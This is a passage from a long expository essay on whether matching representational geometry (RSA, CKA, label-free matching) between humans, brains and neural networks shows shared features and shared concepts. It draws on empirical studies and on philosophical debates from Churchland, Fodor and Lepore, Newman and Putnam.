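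Du and colleagues compared these human dimensions with 66 from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a description of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. At a threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and electronics. ChatGPT had no dimensions for colour or shape, while Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colours. The models also made some distinctions that people's choices did not, such as separating fruit from vegetables.

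This is real overlap, but the thresholds are low. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, and at 0.2 only 4%, so a "shared" dimension can rank objects quite differently in the two systems. ChatGPT's lack of colour may also come partly from the test, since the descriptions covered kinds of object and not the particular photographs people saw.

Since these dimensions come from the models' choices, Du and colleagues also checked two models whose activity they could read. Similarities based on choices correlated with those based on activity at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text. For Qwen2-VL, the similarities based on choices matched people's at 0.70, while those based on activity matched people's at only 0.42. That activity came from the part of the model that processes images, so later processing may have made the choices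 more human-like.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, started from a network's activity instead. They ran 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects through VGG-16, an image classifier, and recorded activity in the layer just before the output. They used this activity to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices. In each set of three pictures, they paired the two with the largest inner product and counted the third as the odd one out. From these choices they derived 70 dimensions for the network, which they compared with 68 derived from people's choices.

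The RSA correlation between the network's similarities and the human similarities was 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the other matches grew gradually weaker. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the human similarities that the full set could explain, so the score did not come from a few strong dimensions.

Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual or semantic without knowing which system it came from. Most human dimensions were semantic, meaning they grouped objects by what the objects are or what people know about them. VGG-16 had more visual dimensions, such as colour and roundness, and more that mixed the two. Other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, the image-text network.

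Even dimensions that seemed to match had different contents. The network's animal dimension gave very low values to some pictures of animals and high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. The network's dimensions had seemed consistent when the researchers tested them with standard tools for interpreting networks, such as generating images that drive a dimension as strongly as possible. The discrepancies became clear only when the researchers compared the network directly with people.

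The two studies used the same human choices, and their results are compatible. People's choices depend more on appearance than a language model's do, and more on meaning than a vision network's do. Both models match people fairly well overall but differ consistently from them in which properties affect their choices.

A larger study suggests that the features networks share with people tend to be semantic. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision networks and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Human raters found a common object or concept in 80% of the most widely shared dimensions and no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared. The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time,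 compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

That difference is reliable but small. The widely shared dimensions also contributed no more to a network's overall similarities than the idiosyncratic ones did, so a score computed from those similarities gives no extra weight to the features that networks are most likely to share with people.

### Matching distances with differently organised units

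RSA and CKA ignore how a network divides its work among its units. To test what the scores could miss as a result, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained twenty networks normally and another twenty with an added term that pulled together the responses of units with the same preferred digit, which made the units specialise. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5% of the time.

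The team compared how the units were organised by treating each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the images. They measured the difference between the clouds of points using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching that best preserves the distances within each cloud. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which units correspond.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
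|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation to ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that drive different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The overlap figures come from attribution, which estimates a unit's contribution to an answer by multiplying the unit's activity by how sensitive the answer is to that activity. In the ordinary networks, the contributions were as spread out as if about 370 of the layer's 800 units had contributed equally, compared with about 315 in the specialist networks.

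Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already shown that RSA and CKA overlook such differences. Their contribution is to change the organisation deliberately while the scores stay the same. They describe the results as "fundamentally different internal architectures", which is a stronger claim than the behavioural evidence supports. The difference in accuracy is significant only when they average over the three strongest levels of blur, not at any single level. The extra training term also changed how sharply units responded and how they were connected, so the grouping of units may not have caused the difference in accuracy. When the team made the term five times stronger, RSA with the ordinary network fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so extreme changes do lower the scores.

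Networks whose units are organised differently can still represent the same features. Both kinds of network could recognise a 7 by its horizontal bar and slanted stroke, with one spreading the work across its units and the other concentrating it in specialised units. The experiment is good evidence that networks with equal scores can differ in mechanism, but weaker evidence that these networks relied on different properties of the images.

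The same team also found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a random 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the whole population. A network could therefore match a brain area's geometry even if nothing in the network corresponds to what most of the area's individual neurons do.

### The same function with different distances

Two networks can also produce identical outputs from very different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer multiplies an input x by a grid of weights W₁ to give the representation, and the second multiplies the representation by W₂ to give the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

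(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so the next layer can undo the transformation. Stretching system A's second axis fivefold in this way leaves its outputs unchanged, but linear CKA with the original is only 0.39, and RSA with a Pearson correlation is 0.28.

Braun and colleagues derived every solution to such a task and found even more freedom, because the representation can also carry information that the task doesn't require. In one network that assigned items to places in a category hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' representations in the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they rearranged the representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

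The geometry becomes fixed only under further constraints. One is that the network solves the task with the smallest possible value of

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs. The first term is the size of the representations and the second is the size of the output weights. All the networks that reach this minimum have the same geometry, apart from its overall orientation, and the training data determine what it is.

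Braun and colleagues also found that having to tolerate small random errors in its weights would push a network towards such a solution. The expected error on the task grows with this same sum, provided that the weight errors in each layer have a suitable size, so the constrained geometry helps. Neither tolerating noisy inputs nor performing well on new data requires this geometry.

This makes the elephants less worrying. Synapses are noisy, and common training methods tend to favour small weights, so both brains and networks may be pushed towards constrained solutions. The digit network's geometry reflected the task until the researchers altered it. The analysis establishes which geometries are possible, but provides little evidence about how often training produces the strange ones.

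The team's simulations are more damaging to the inference that two networks use the same features if one linearly predicts the other. How well one network predicted another depended mainly on whether their geometries were constrained, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Networks that carried a lot of irrelevant information were good at predicting the activity of networks that computed a different function.

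### The argument that hard tasks force the same features

*Contravariance Theory* offers the most developed defence of premise 4. Its central idea is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that succeed at them are likely to have found similar ones. The paper turns this into theorems for networks whose units output zero until their input exceeds a threshold and then respond in proportion, as those in most image classifiers do. A unit counts as used if some of the task's inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer responds to it.

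The switch puts a kink in the unit's response, and no invertible linear map can smooth a kink away. This is why used units must correspond when linear maps relate two networks at successive layers. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this design can solve the task, and d the number of units in the layer. Then

share of units with a counterpart ≥ m / d

If a task requires at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units must have counterparts. A second theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and a linear map relates their final layers, they must also match at every earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

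If these conditions held for people and networks, the theorems would establish both that they share features and that they use them, since the theorems cover only units that affect the next layer. The two previous experiments don't contradict the theorems, because recognising digits is an easy task and a purely linear network has no kinks to fix its axes. Braun and colleagues also changed the geometry of nonlinear networks without altering their outputs, but they used methods such as duplicating units, which the theorem about earlier layers rules out.

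It's doubtful, though, that brains and large networks meet the conditions. The paper argues that large networks may use a fair share of their units, because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and measuring the share would require removing units, or retraining narrower networks, until performance falls. For brains, the paper speculates that evolution favours minimal solutions because they save energy. But brains also have to survive the loss of cells, which favours duplication. The mouse recordings suggest considerable redundancy, at least for the distances between the stimuli in those experiments.

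Another condition is that both systems solve the same task with closely matching outputs. People and image classifiers don't meet it, as their disagreements about controversial images show. Language models are trained to predict text, which is only a small part of what people do. A version of the theorem tolerates some mismatch, but it depends on constants that the paper doesn't calculate, so we don't know whether the actual mismatch is small enough. The paper predicts a weaker match between systems that learn different tasks in the same world.

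Where the theorems apply also depends on the network's design. In transformers, they apply to the attention mechanism and to the units inside each block, but they don't fix the axes of the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to. Researchers usually read a language model's representations from this stream.

Even networks that met every condition of the theorems could have low RSA and CKA scores, because the theorems don't fix how many copies of each feature a network has. *Contravariance Theory* notes that similarities produced by this duplication can completely dominate the raw score. A near-perfect linear CKA score guarantees the kind of linear match that the theorems assume, but scores between networks and brains are rarely that high. On this argument, shared success at hard tasks is better evidence of shared features than a high similarity score is.

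### Changing a feature and observing behaviour

Steering words along semantic axes showed that a model's answers can depend on those axes. To find out whether a network normally uses a feature, researchers can remove that feature's direction from the network's activity and check which answers change. Removing the first axis would destroy system A's distinction between animals and tools, but it would not affect the output of the copy that depends only on the second axis. The experiment would thus distinguish two systems that have a similarity score of 1. Removing an unrelated direction with the same variance would be a useful control, because any large disturbance may harm performance.

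For 10 million triplets, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues removed one extracted dimension at a time from the human or the network weights and recalculated the probability of each choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for VGG-16. In a sizeable fraction of cases, they found that people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, as when one person rejects the flamingo for being alive and another for being pink.

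This is good evidence that matching choices can have different explanations. However, the researchers deleted dimensions from a statistical summary of the choices, not from the network or from anyone's brain. VGG-16 also never performs the odd-one-out task; the researchers calculated its choices from its activity. So the test can't show which dimensions the network needs to classify images.

Researchers can also change a network's whole geometry. Google DeepMind (2025) described a method for bringing vision models' representations closer to human judgments, and reported that it improved the models' robustness and generalisation. In the study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues examined nine models further trained on human similarity judgments. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other networks. A more human-like geometry seems to accompany better performance, but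 this kind of training changes many features at once, so the results can't show which of them the models use.

Nobody can delete a chosen direction from a person's brain activity. Brain stimulation and brain damage come closest, but they affect patches of tissue, each of which may contribute to many features. Changing what people see is much easier. When Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues edited the colour, shape or background of pictures, the corresponding dimensions in VGG-16 mostly changed as expected. Showing people the same edited pictures would test whether the same properties affect their choices. If painting a fire engine grey changes people's odd-one-out choice but not the network's, people and the network were relying on different features, even if they agreed about the original picture.

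Researchers can also intervene on both people and models through instructions, for example by asking people to judge objects by their use and ignore their appearance, and putting the same request in a model's prompt. Du and colleagues suggest that prompts emphasising an attribute such as "red" could bring models' choices closer to people's. Testing whether the same instruction shifts both people's and models' choices on the same triplets would be a stronger test of a shared feature.

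Such experiments show which properties affect people's behaviour, but not which brain activity is responsible. Recording brain activity during the experiment would help. If editing a picture changes both a person's choice and the activity that matched the network, that activity is more likely to be a cause of the choice. It could still be a by-product of processing elsewhere, and only intervening on the brain could rule that out.

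## Whether the same structure means the same concepts

Systems A and B have identical geometries if we ignore the labels "dog", "wolf" and so on. A's wolf is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, 4 from the next and at least 10 from everything else, and so is B's cat. If a concept were only a position in such a structure, A's response to a wolf and B's response to a cat would be the same concept.

Researchers usually avoid this result by supplying the labels. To compute RSA or CKA, they have to know which picture or word produced each response, so the score already combines structure with information about what each system was responding to. According to premise 5, systems that use the same structure have the same concepts. The plausibility of this premise depends on how much of a concept is structure and how much is a connection to the things it is about.

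### Concepts as positions in a space

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an internal representation need not resemble what it represents. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for this match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations. In 1998, Shimon Edelman applied the idea to vision, proposing that a visual system can represent an object's shape by its similarity to a few familiar shapes.

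The philosopher Paul Churchland went further and made similarity the basis of meaning. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate his view with a space of activity that learning has divided into regions. Each region is a concept, and its centre is the concept's prototype, or most typical example. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) compares the space to a map whose many dimensions chart similarities and differences instead of territory.

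This view explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster after a related one, and treat some members of a category as better examples than others. But it raises the problem of unmatched columns. If a concept is a position in a space with one axis per neuron, two people with different numbers of neurons have no space in common. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had no account of when two spaces are the same.

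Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the axes don't have to match. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. They measured this by correlating the distances between items in one network with those in another, which is essentially RSA. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that the paper that introduced RSA to neuroscience cites Laakso and Cottrell's work as an inspiration.

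To test the proposal, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the light from each sample in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. For example, one code gave the intensity at 12 wavelengths as decimals, another gave the same intensities as binary digits, and another numbered the samples from 1 to 627. Five networks learned from each code, starting from different random weights.

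Distances correlated above 0.87 between networks that used the same code. Correlations stayed above 0.8 across the three codes based on wavelengths, but were somewhat lower with the networks that had received only numbers. A fuller article in 2000 also reported highly correlated distances among networks with different numbers of units.

The result shows that systems with different inputs and different units can arrive at similar geometries, which Fodor and Lepore had doubted anyone could establish. But it is less surprising than it sounds, because all the networks learned the same five colour names, and much of the agreement may come from those five groups. Two of the codes also had almost identical geometries before any learning. Even the numbers carried information about colour, because the samples were in order, with all the reds first and then the yellows.

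### What gives the axes their meaning

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) reply that Laakso and Cottrell solved a different problem. The axes of a network's activity space are its units, while the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as being alive. Networks with different units can have similar distances between their patterns of activity, but showing that those patterns have similar meanings requires a further argument.

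Premise 4 supplies part of that argument. If the same properties of the items produce the distances in both systems, and both systems use those properties, the axes are more than arbitrary units. But their meaning has to come from something other than position in the space, because the axes define positions. Fodor and Lepore take Churchland's answer to be a causal one, that an axis stands for redness because red things affect it. They ask why the same answer wouldn't work for the concept of a dog, since dogs presumably affect that concept too. If it does work, position in the space doesn't help determine what the concept means.

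A mixed theory can meet this objection. It keeps a role for structure but gives up the claim that structure alone fixes meaning. Causal links may fix some meanings directly, while others depend on relations between concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, give the example of a strike in baseball. Nobody can have that concept without having concepts such as batter and swing, however many strikes they see.

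Fodor and Lepore also consider what happens when one system has an axis that the other lacks. The geometry doesn't determine whether the extra axis matters to sharing a concept. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match perfectly on the axes they share, yet it would be odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock. But if one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, that hardly seems to matter to whether they share a concept of Nebraska.

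Experiments can reduce this problem but not remove it. If the stimuli include turtles as well as rocks, RSA on all of each person's brain activity will show the disagreement about what is alive. Researchers still have to decide how much people can disagree and still share a concept, and no similarity measure provides that threshold.

Their broadest objection is that similarity between concepts can't replace sameness. A fake diamond is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may not want a fake, so an explanation of what she buys has to get the concept exactly right. Things are similar only in particular respects, and those respects can affect what people infer and do. Similarity also doesn't carry over from words to sentences. Cats are like leopards, and leopards are like explosions in being dangerous, but no part of a sentence about an explosion means anything like "cat".

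These examples are strong evidence against using a single overall score to measure how far two systems share meanings, but weaker evidence against comparing the systems in a specified respect, such as which animals each treats as dangerous. They also show that comparisons of single words and pictures don't test whether the two systems combine concepts in the same way.

### Whether structure is too easy to match

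The mathematician Max Newman raised a different difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that we learn almost nothing from a claim about structure alone, because in any collection with enough members, some relation among them has the claimed structure.

We can label any six states of a brain dog, wolf, cat, hammer, saw and axe, and define the "distance" between each pair as the number for that pair in system A's table. The six states then have exactly A's geometry, regardless of what the brain was doing. If shared structure were enough for shared concepts, every system with six states would have A's concepts.

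The obvious reply to Newman's objection is that the relation must be real and chosen before the researcher looks for a match. RSA meets this condition when the researcher fixes the distance measure in advance, and most pairs of systems then do not match. The objection applies more strongly to flexible methods that can fit almost any responses, such as unpenalised regression on many units.

A brain or network has many real relations, so choosing a real one is not quite enough. The same activity can have one geometry under correlation distance and another under Euclidean distance. The geometry that matters for concepts is presumably the one that affects what the system does next. Anyone who grants premise 4 has already accepted that the system uses the structure, so Newman's objection is more a reason to take that premise seriously than a separate refutation of premise 5.

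### Matching items without labels

The objection that structural matches are easy to get can also be tested. If many arrangements fit equally well, a search using only the distances within each system should fail to identify which items correspond. If the search finds the right pairing, the structure must be distinctive.

Goldstone and Rogosky built a simple network for this purpose. It holds a number between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of an item in one system with an item in the other, and all the numbers start near 0.5. A pairing of item q with item x gains support from every other pairing, of r with y, that is consistent with it:

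support(q, x) = Σ exp(−|d(q, r) − d(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (n − 1)

Here d is the distance between two items in the same system, C(r, y) is the current strength of the other pairing, and n is the number of items in the smaller system. Rival pairings of the same item inhibit one another. The network updates all the pairing strengths thousands of times, and most of them settle near 0 or 1.

In the worked example, suppose the network has already paired A's dog with B's dog. A's wolf is 1 unit from A's dog, while B's wolf is 5 units from B's dog. These distances differ by 4, so they contribute exp(−4), or about 0.02, to pairing the two wolves. B's cat is 1 unit from B's dog, just as A's wolf is from A's dog, so these distances contribute exp(0), or 1, to pairing A's wolf with B's cat.

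Goldstone and Rogosky tested the method on simulated concepts. They scattered points at random on a plane, copied them with a little noise, and checked whether the network paired every point with its own copy. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Items in each system | Noise | Runs with every item correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | below 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.8% |
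| 15 | 0.3% | 92% | less than one in a trillion |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 17% | less than one in a trillion |

At the lower noise level, larger systems were easier to match, even though they have many more possible incorrect matches. Each additional item adds distances that help identify the others. In one test, two points had the same set of distances to the remaining points, and the network still told them apart using the distances among those other points.

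The method tolerated very little noise, however. Doubling the noise from 0.3% to 0.6% cut the success rate for 15 items from 92% to 17%. The second system was also a copy of the first, so a correct answer always existed. Two people, or a person and a network, differ by far more than this, and each may have concepts with no counterpart in the other.

In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the idea to real data, comparing conceptual systems derived from text, images and sounds. They found that a concept tends to have a distinctive pattern of similarities that recurs across systems, and that adding concepts and systems makes it easier to match concepts correctly. Newer search methods tolerate much more noise than Goldstone and Rogosky's did, but they still make many mistakes. For the best vision networks that Takahashi and colleagues tested, the matching paired only about 20% of objects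 with the same objects in the human data.

A success rate of 20% among 1,854 objects is far above chance, so the structure is not trivial in Newman's sense. But a successful match does not establish that the matched items are the same concept. Two of the 720 ways to pair A's items with B's preserve every distance, and neither pairs the two wolves. One pairs A's wolf with B's cat, and the other pairs A's animals with B's tools. Researchers can recognise such errors only because they know which item produced each response, and they use that knowledge to calculate the method's accuracy.

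A single piece of outside information can make matching much more accurate. When Goldstone and Rogosky told the network one correct pairing, its accuracy on 15 items rose from 31% to well above 35.6%, the level expected if the hint had helped with that item alone. In another test, the network did best when it used both the distances within each system and the similarity of the items' absolute positions, which stood for what the items look like. They conclude that relations between concepts and connections to the world strengthen each other.

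### Colours that could change places

Colour is the classic example of a structure that might match another in more than one way. If 12 hues are spaced evenly around a circle, turning the circle by one step, or reflecting it so that red and green change places, leaves every distance the same. There are 24 such rotations and reflections, counting the one that moves nothing, so a search without labels would find 24 equally good matches.

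Human colour space is not so regular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for instance, so exchanging the two would change their distances from black and white. Kawakita and colleagues tested how much this irregularity helps by comparing people's similarity judgments of 93 colours with those of two OpenAI models. Without using labels, they aligned GPT-4's similarity structure well with that of people who have typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well.

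This is good evidence that the models' judgments reflect the particular structure of human colour similarity, but it doesn't show that the models could recognise red. A system that learned about colour only from text might correctly place red between orange and purple and still be unable to pick out a red apple. Whether it would have the concept of red depends on whether recognition is part of the concept.

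PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* describes a study that aligned different people's brain responses using black-and-white images, then tested whether information about colour carried over from one brain to another. Success in such a test makes it unlikely that one person's brain responds to red the way another's responds to green, but it doesn't show whether the same pattern comes with the same experience.

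That remaining doubt concerns experience more than concepts. If one person's experiences of red and green were swapped relative to another's, both would still call ripe tomatoes red, stop at the same traffic lights and learn the same facts about colour. Many philosophers would say they share the concept of red, because both apply it to the same things. The swap is a problem for anyone who identifies experiences with positions in a structure, but it gives little reason to think the two people mean different things by "red".

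### What a state responds to

Two systems that respond to different properties pose a more serious problem for premise 5. Suppose four objects range in even steps from a steel ball, the roundest and shiniest, to a brick, the most angular and dullest. One system arranges them by shape and the other by shininess. Their geometries are identical, and matching without labels would pair every object correctly. But the systems would disagree about a ball of chalk, which the first would place near the steel ball and the second near the brick.

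Dujmović and colleagues produced matches of this kind with networks that relied on a single pixel. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, they illustrate the philosophical background with two people who represent dogs in the same position but on different axes. One represents dogs as small and of medium speed, and the other as slightly useful and moderately furry, so the two clearly think of dogs differently.

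Premise 4 rules out such cases by requiring the match to rest on the same features. But if concepts were only structure, this requirement would have no justification. The intuition that shape and shininess are different concepts, even when their geometries match, is evidence that a state's meaning depends partly on what it responds to.

A defender of structure can reply that the match would not hold in a larger system. The two systems would eventually encounter a ball of chalk, or learn that shape affects how things roll and shininess affects how they glint in the sun. Different properties relate differently to everything else, so a sufficiently complete structure would distinguish them. This reply is strong for complete systems but helps much less with actual experiments, which compare a few thousand items at most.

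Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is meant to refute even the complete version. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition from water, though it looks, tastes and behaves the same. Two people who are alike in every internal respect, one on each planet, would have identical structures. Putnam argued that the word "water" would nevertheless refer to a different substance for each of them. Anyone who accepts this must reject premise 5 as a general principle, because no internal comparison could detect the difference.

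Externalist theories require more than shared structure. On one version, which Kieval summarises, an internal state represents a kind of thing if it reliably responds to that kind and has the function of doing so. This view has the advantage of allowing for error. If a state has the function of detecting dogs, its response to a fox is an error. The Brains Blog's *Anxiety about the internal* objects that similarity alone doesn't determine when a representation is right or wrong. A fox is fairly similar to a dog, and that degree of similarity doesn't make it a mistake to treat one as the other.

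Some philosophers treat clusters of activity, rather than exact positions, as concepts. They do this to try to get a yes-or-no answer from the geometry, since a new item either falls in a cluster or doesn't. As Kieval explains, two networks could then represent the same property if the same training items form a cluster in each, even if the clusters have different positions. This works well for A and B's agreement about animals and tools. But to find out what property a cluster stands for, a researcher has to examine the items that fall into it, and so relies on what the system responds to as well as on its structure.

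Externalism is compatible with networks having concepts. Training an image classifier on labelled photographs strengthens states that respond to dogs and corrects those that respond to foxes, which could plausibly give a state the function of detecting dogs. A language model's connection to dogs is less direct, since it learns from the writing of people who have met them. Externalists disagree about whether an indirect connection is enough, both for language models and for people, who have many concepts of things they know only from books.

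The dispute also affects how to interpret RSA results. Kieval and the philosopher Adina Roskies think that comparing geometries can help show what a brain represents. The best case for this view combines a match between geometries with other evidence. If IT cortex responds to animals, damage or stimulation there affects recognition, and individual differences in its geometry predict differences in people's judgments, it is reasonable to interpret the geometry as part of how people represent animals. Psychologists accept less direct evidence when they infer mental images from reaction times. The objection is that the match adds little to this case by itself, because different properties can produce it. Experiments by Dujmović and colleagues support this objection.

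### How much overlap is enough

Fodor insisted that two people share a concept only if their concepts are identical. He argued that the notion of similar concepts, which was meant to replace identity, presupposes it. For example, two people's concepts of George Washington might be called similar because the two share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are identical, the explanation still depends on identity, and if they are only similar, their similarity also has to be explained.

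Goldstone and Rogosky avoid the circularity by starting from distances within each person's system, so they don't need to count shared beliefs. They also require concepts to correspond rather than to be identical. John may believe that mushrooms grow from seeds while Joan knows that they grow from spores, but John's concept of a mushroom still corresponds to Joan's if, of all his concepts, it plays the role closest to hers. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond because John's concept of a crocodile is a better match.

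Goldstone and Rogosky found that correspondences in their simulations usually end up all or nothing, and they offer this as an explanation of why people speak of simply having the same concept. But the network is designed to push each pairing towards 0 or 1, so this result is weak evidence that sharing itself is all or nothing. Two concepts can also correspond when nobody would call them the same, as A's wolf and B's cat do.

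If any difference in structure meant a different concept, few people would share a concept of a dog. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* cites studies that compare concepts between individuals and between languages. Marti and others (2023) estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning among speakers of the same language. Thompson and others (2020) compared 41 languages and found that words for numbers and family relations align well, while words for natural kinds and everyday artefacts align much less well.

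A more reasonable standard is whether two systems' concepts overlap enough for them to communicate and draw the same inferences, as people do without having identical concepts. The same reasoning supports judging networks against how closely people agree with one another. By this standard, concepts are shared to a degree, and how much overlap is enough can depend on the purpose.

A and B would meet that standard for some purposes. If A could tell B that there is a dog in the garden, B would expect the right animal. But if A warned B about a parasite in dogs and similar animals, B would think of different animals than A meant, because they disagree about which animals are similar to dogs. They share enough of the concept to identify dogs, but not enough to extend a new fact about dogs to the same other animals.

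A standard that depends on purpose is weak because someone can lower it until any system passes. For example, almost every network with a decent similarity score shares enough with people to separate animals from tools. To make a claim of shared concepts informative, a researcher would have to state which inferences matter before computing the score, then teach people and the network the same new fact and record which other items each applies it to.
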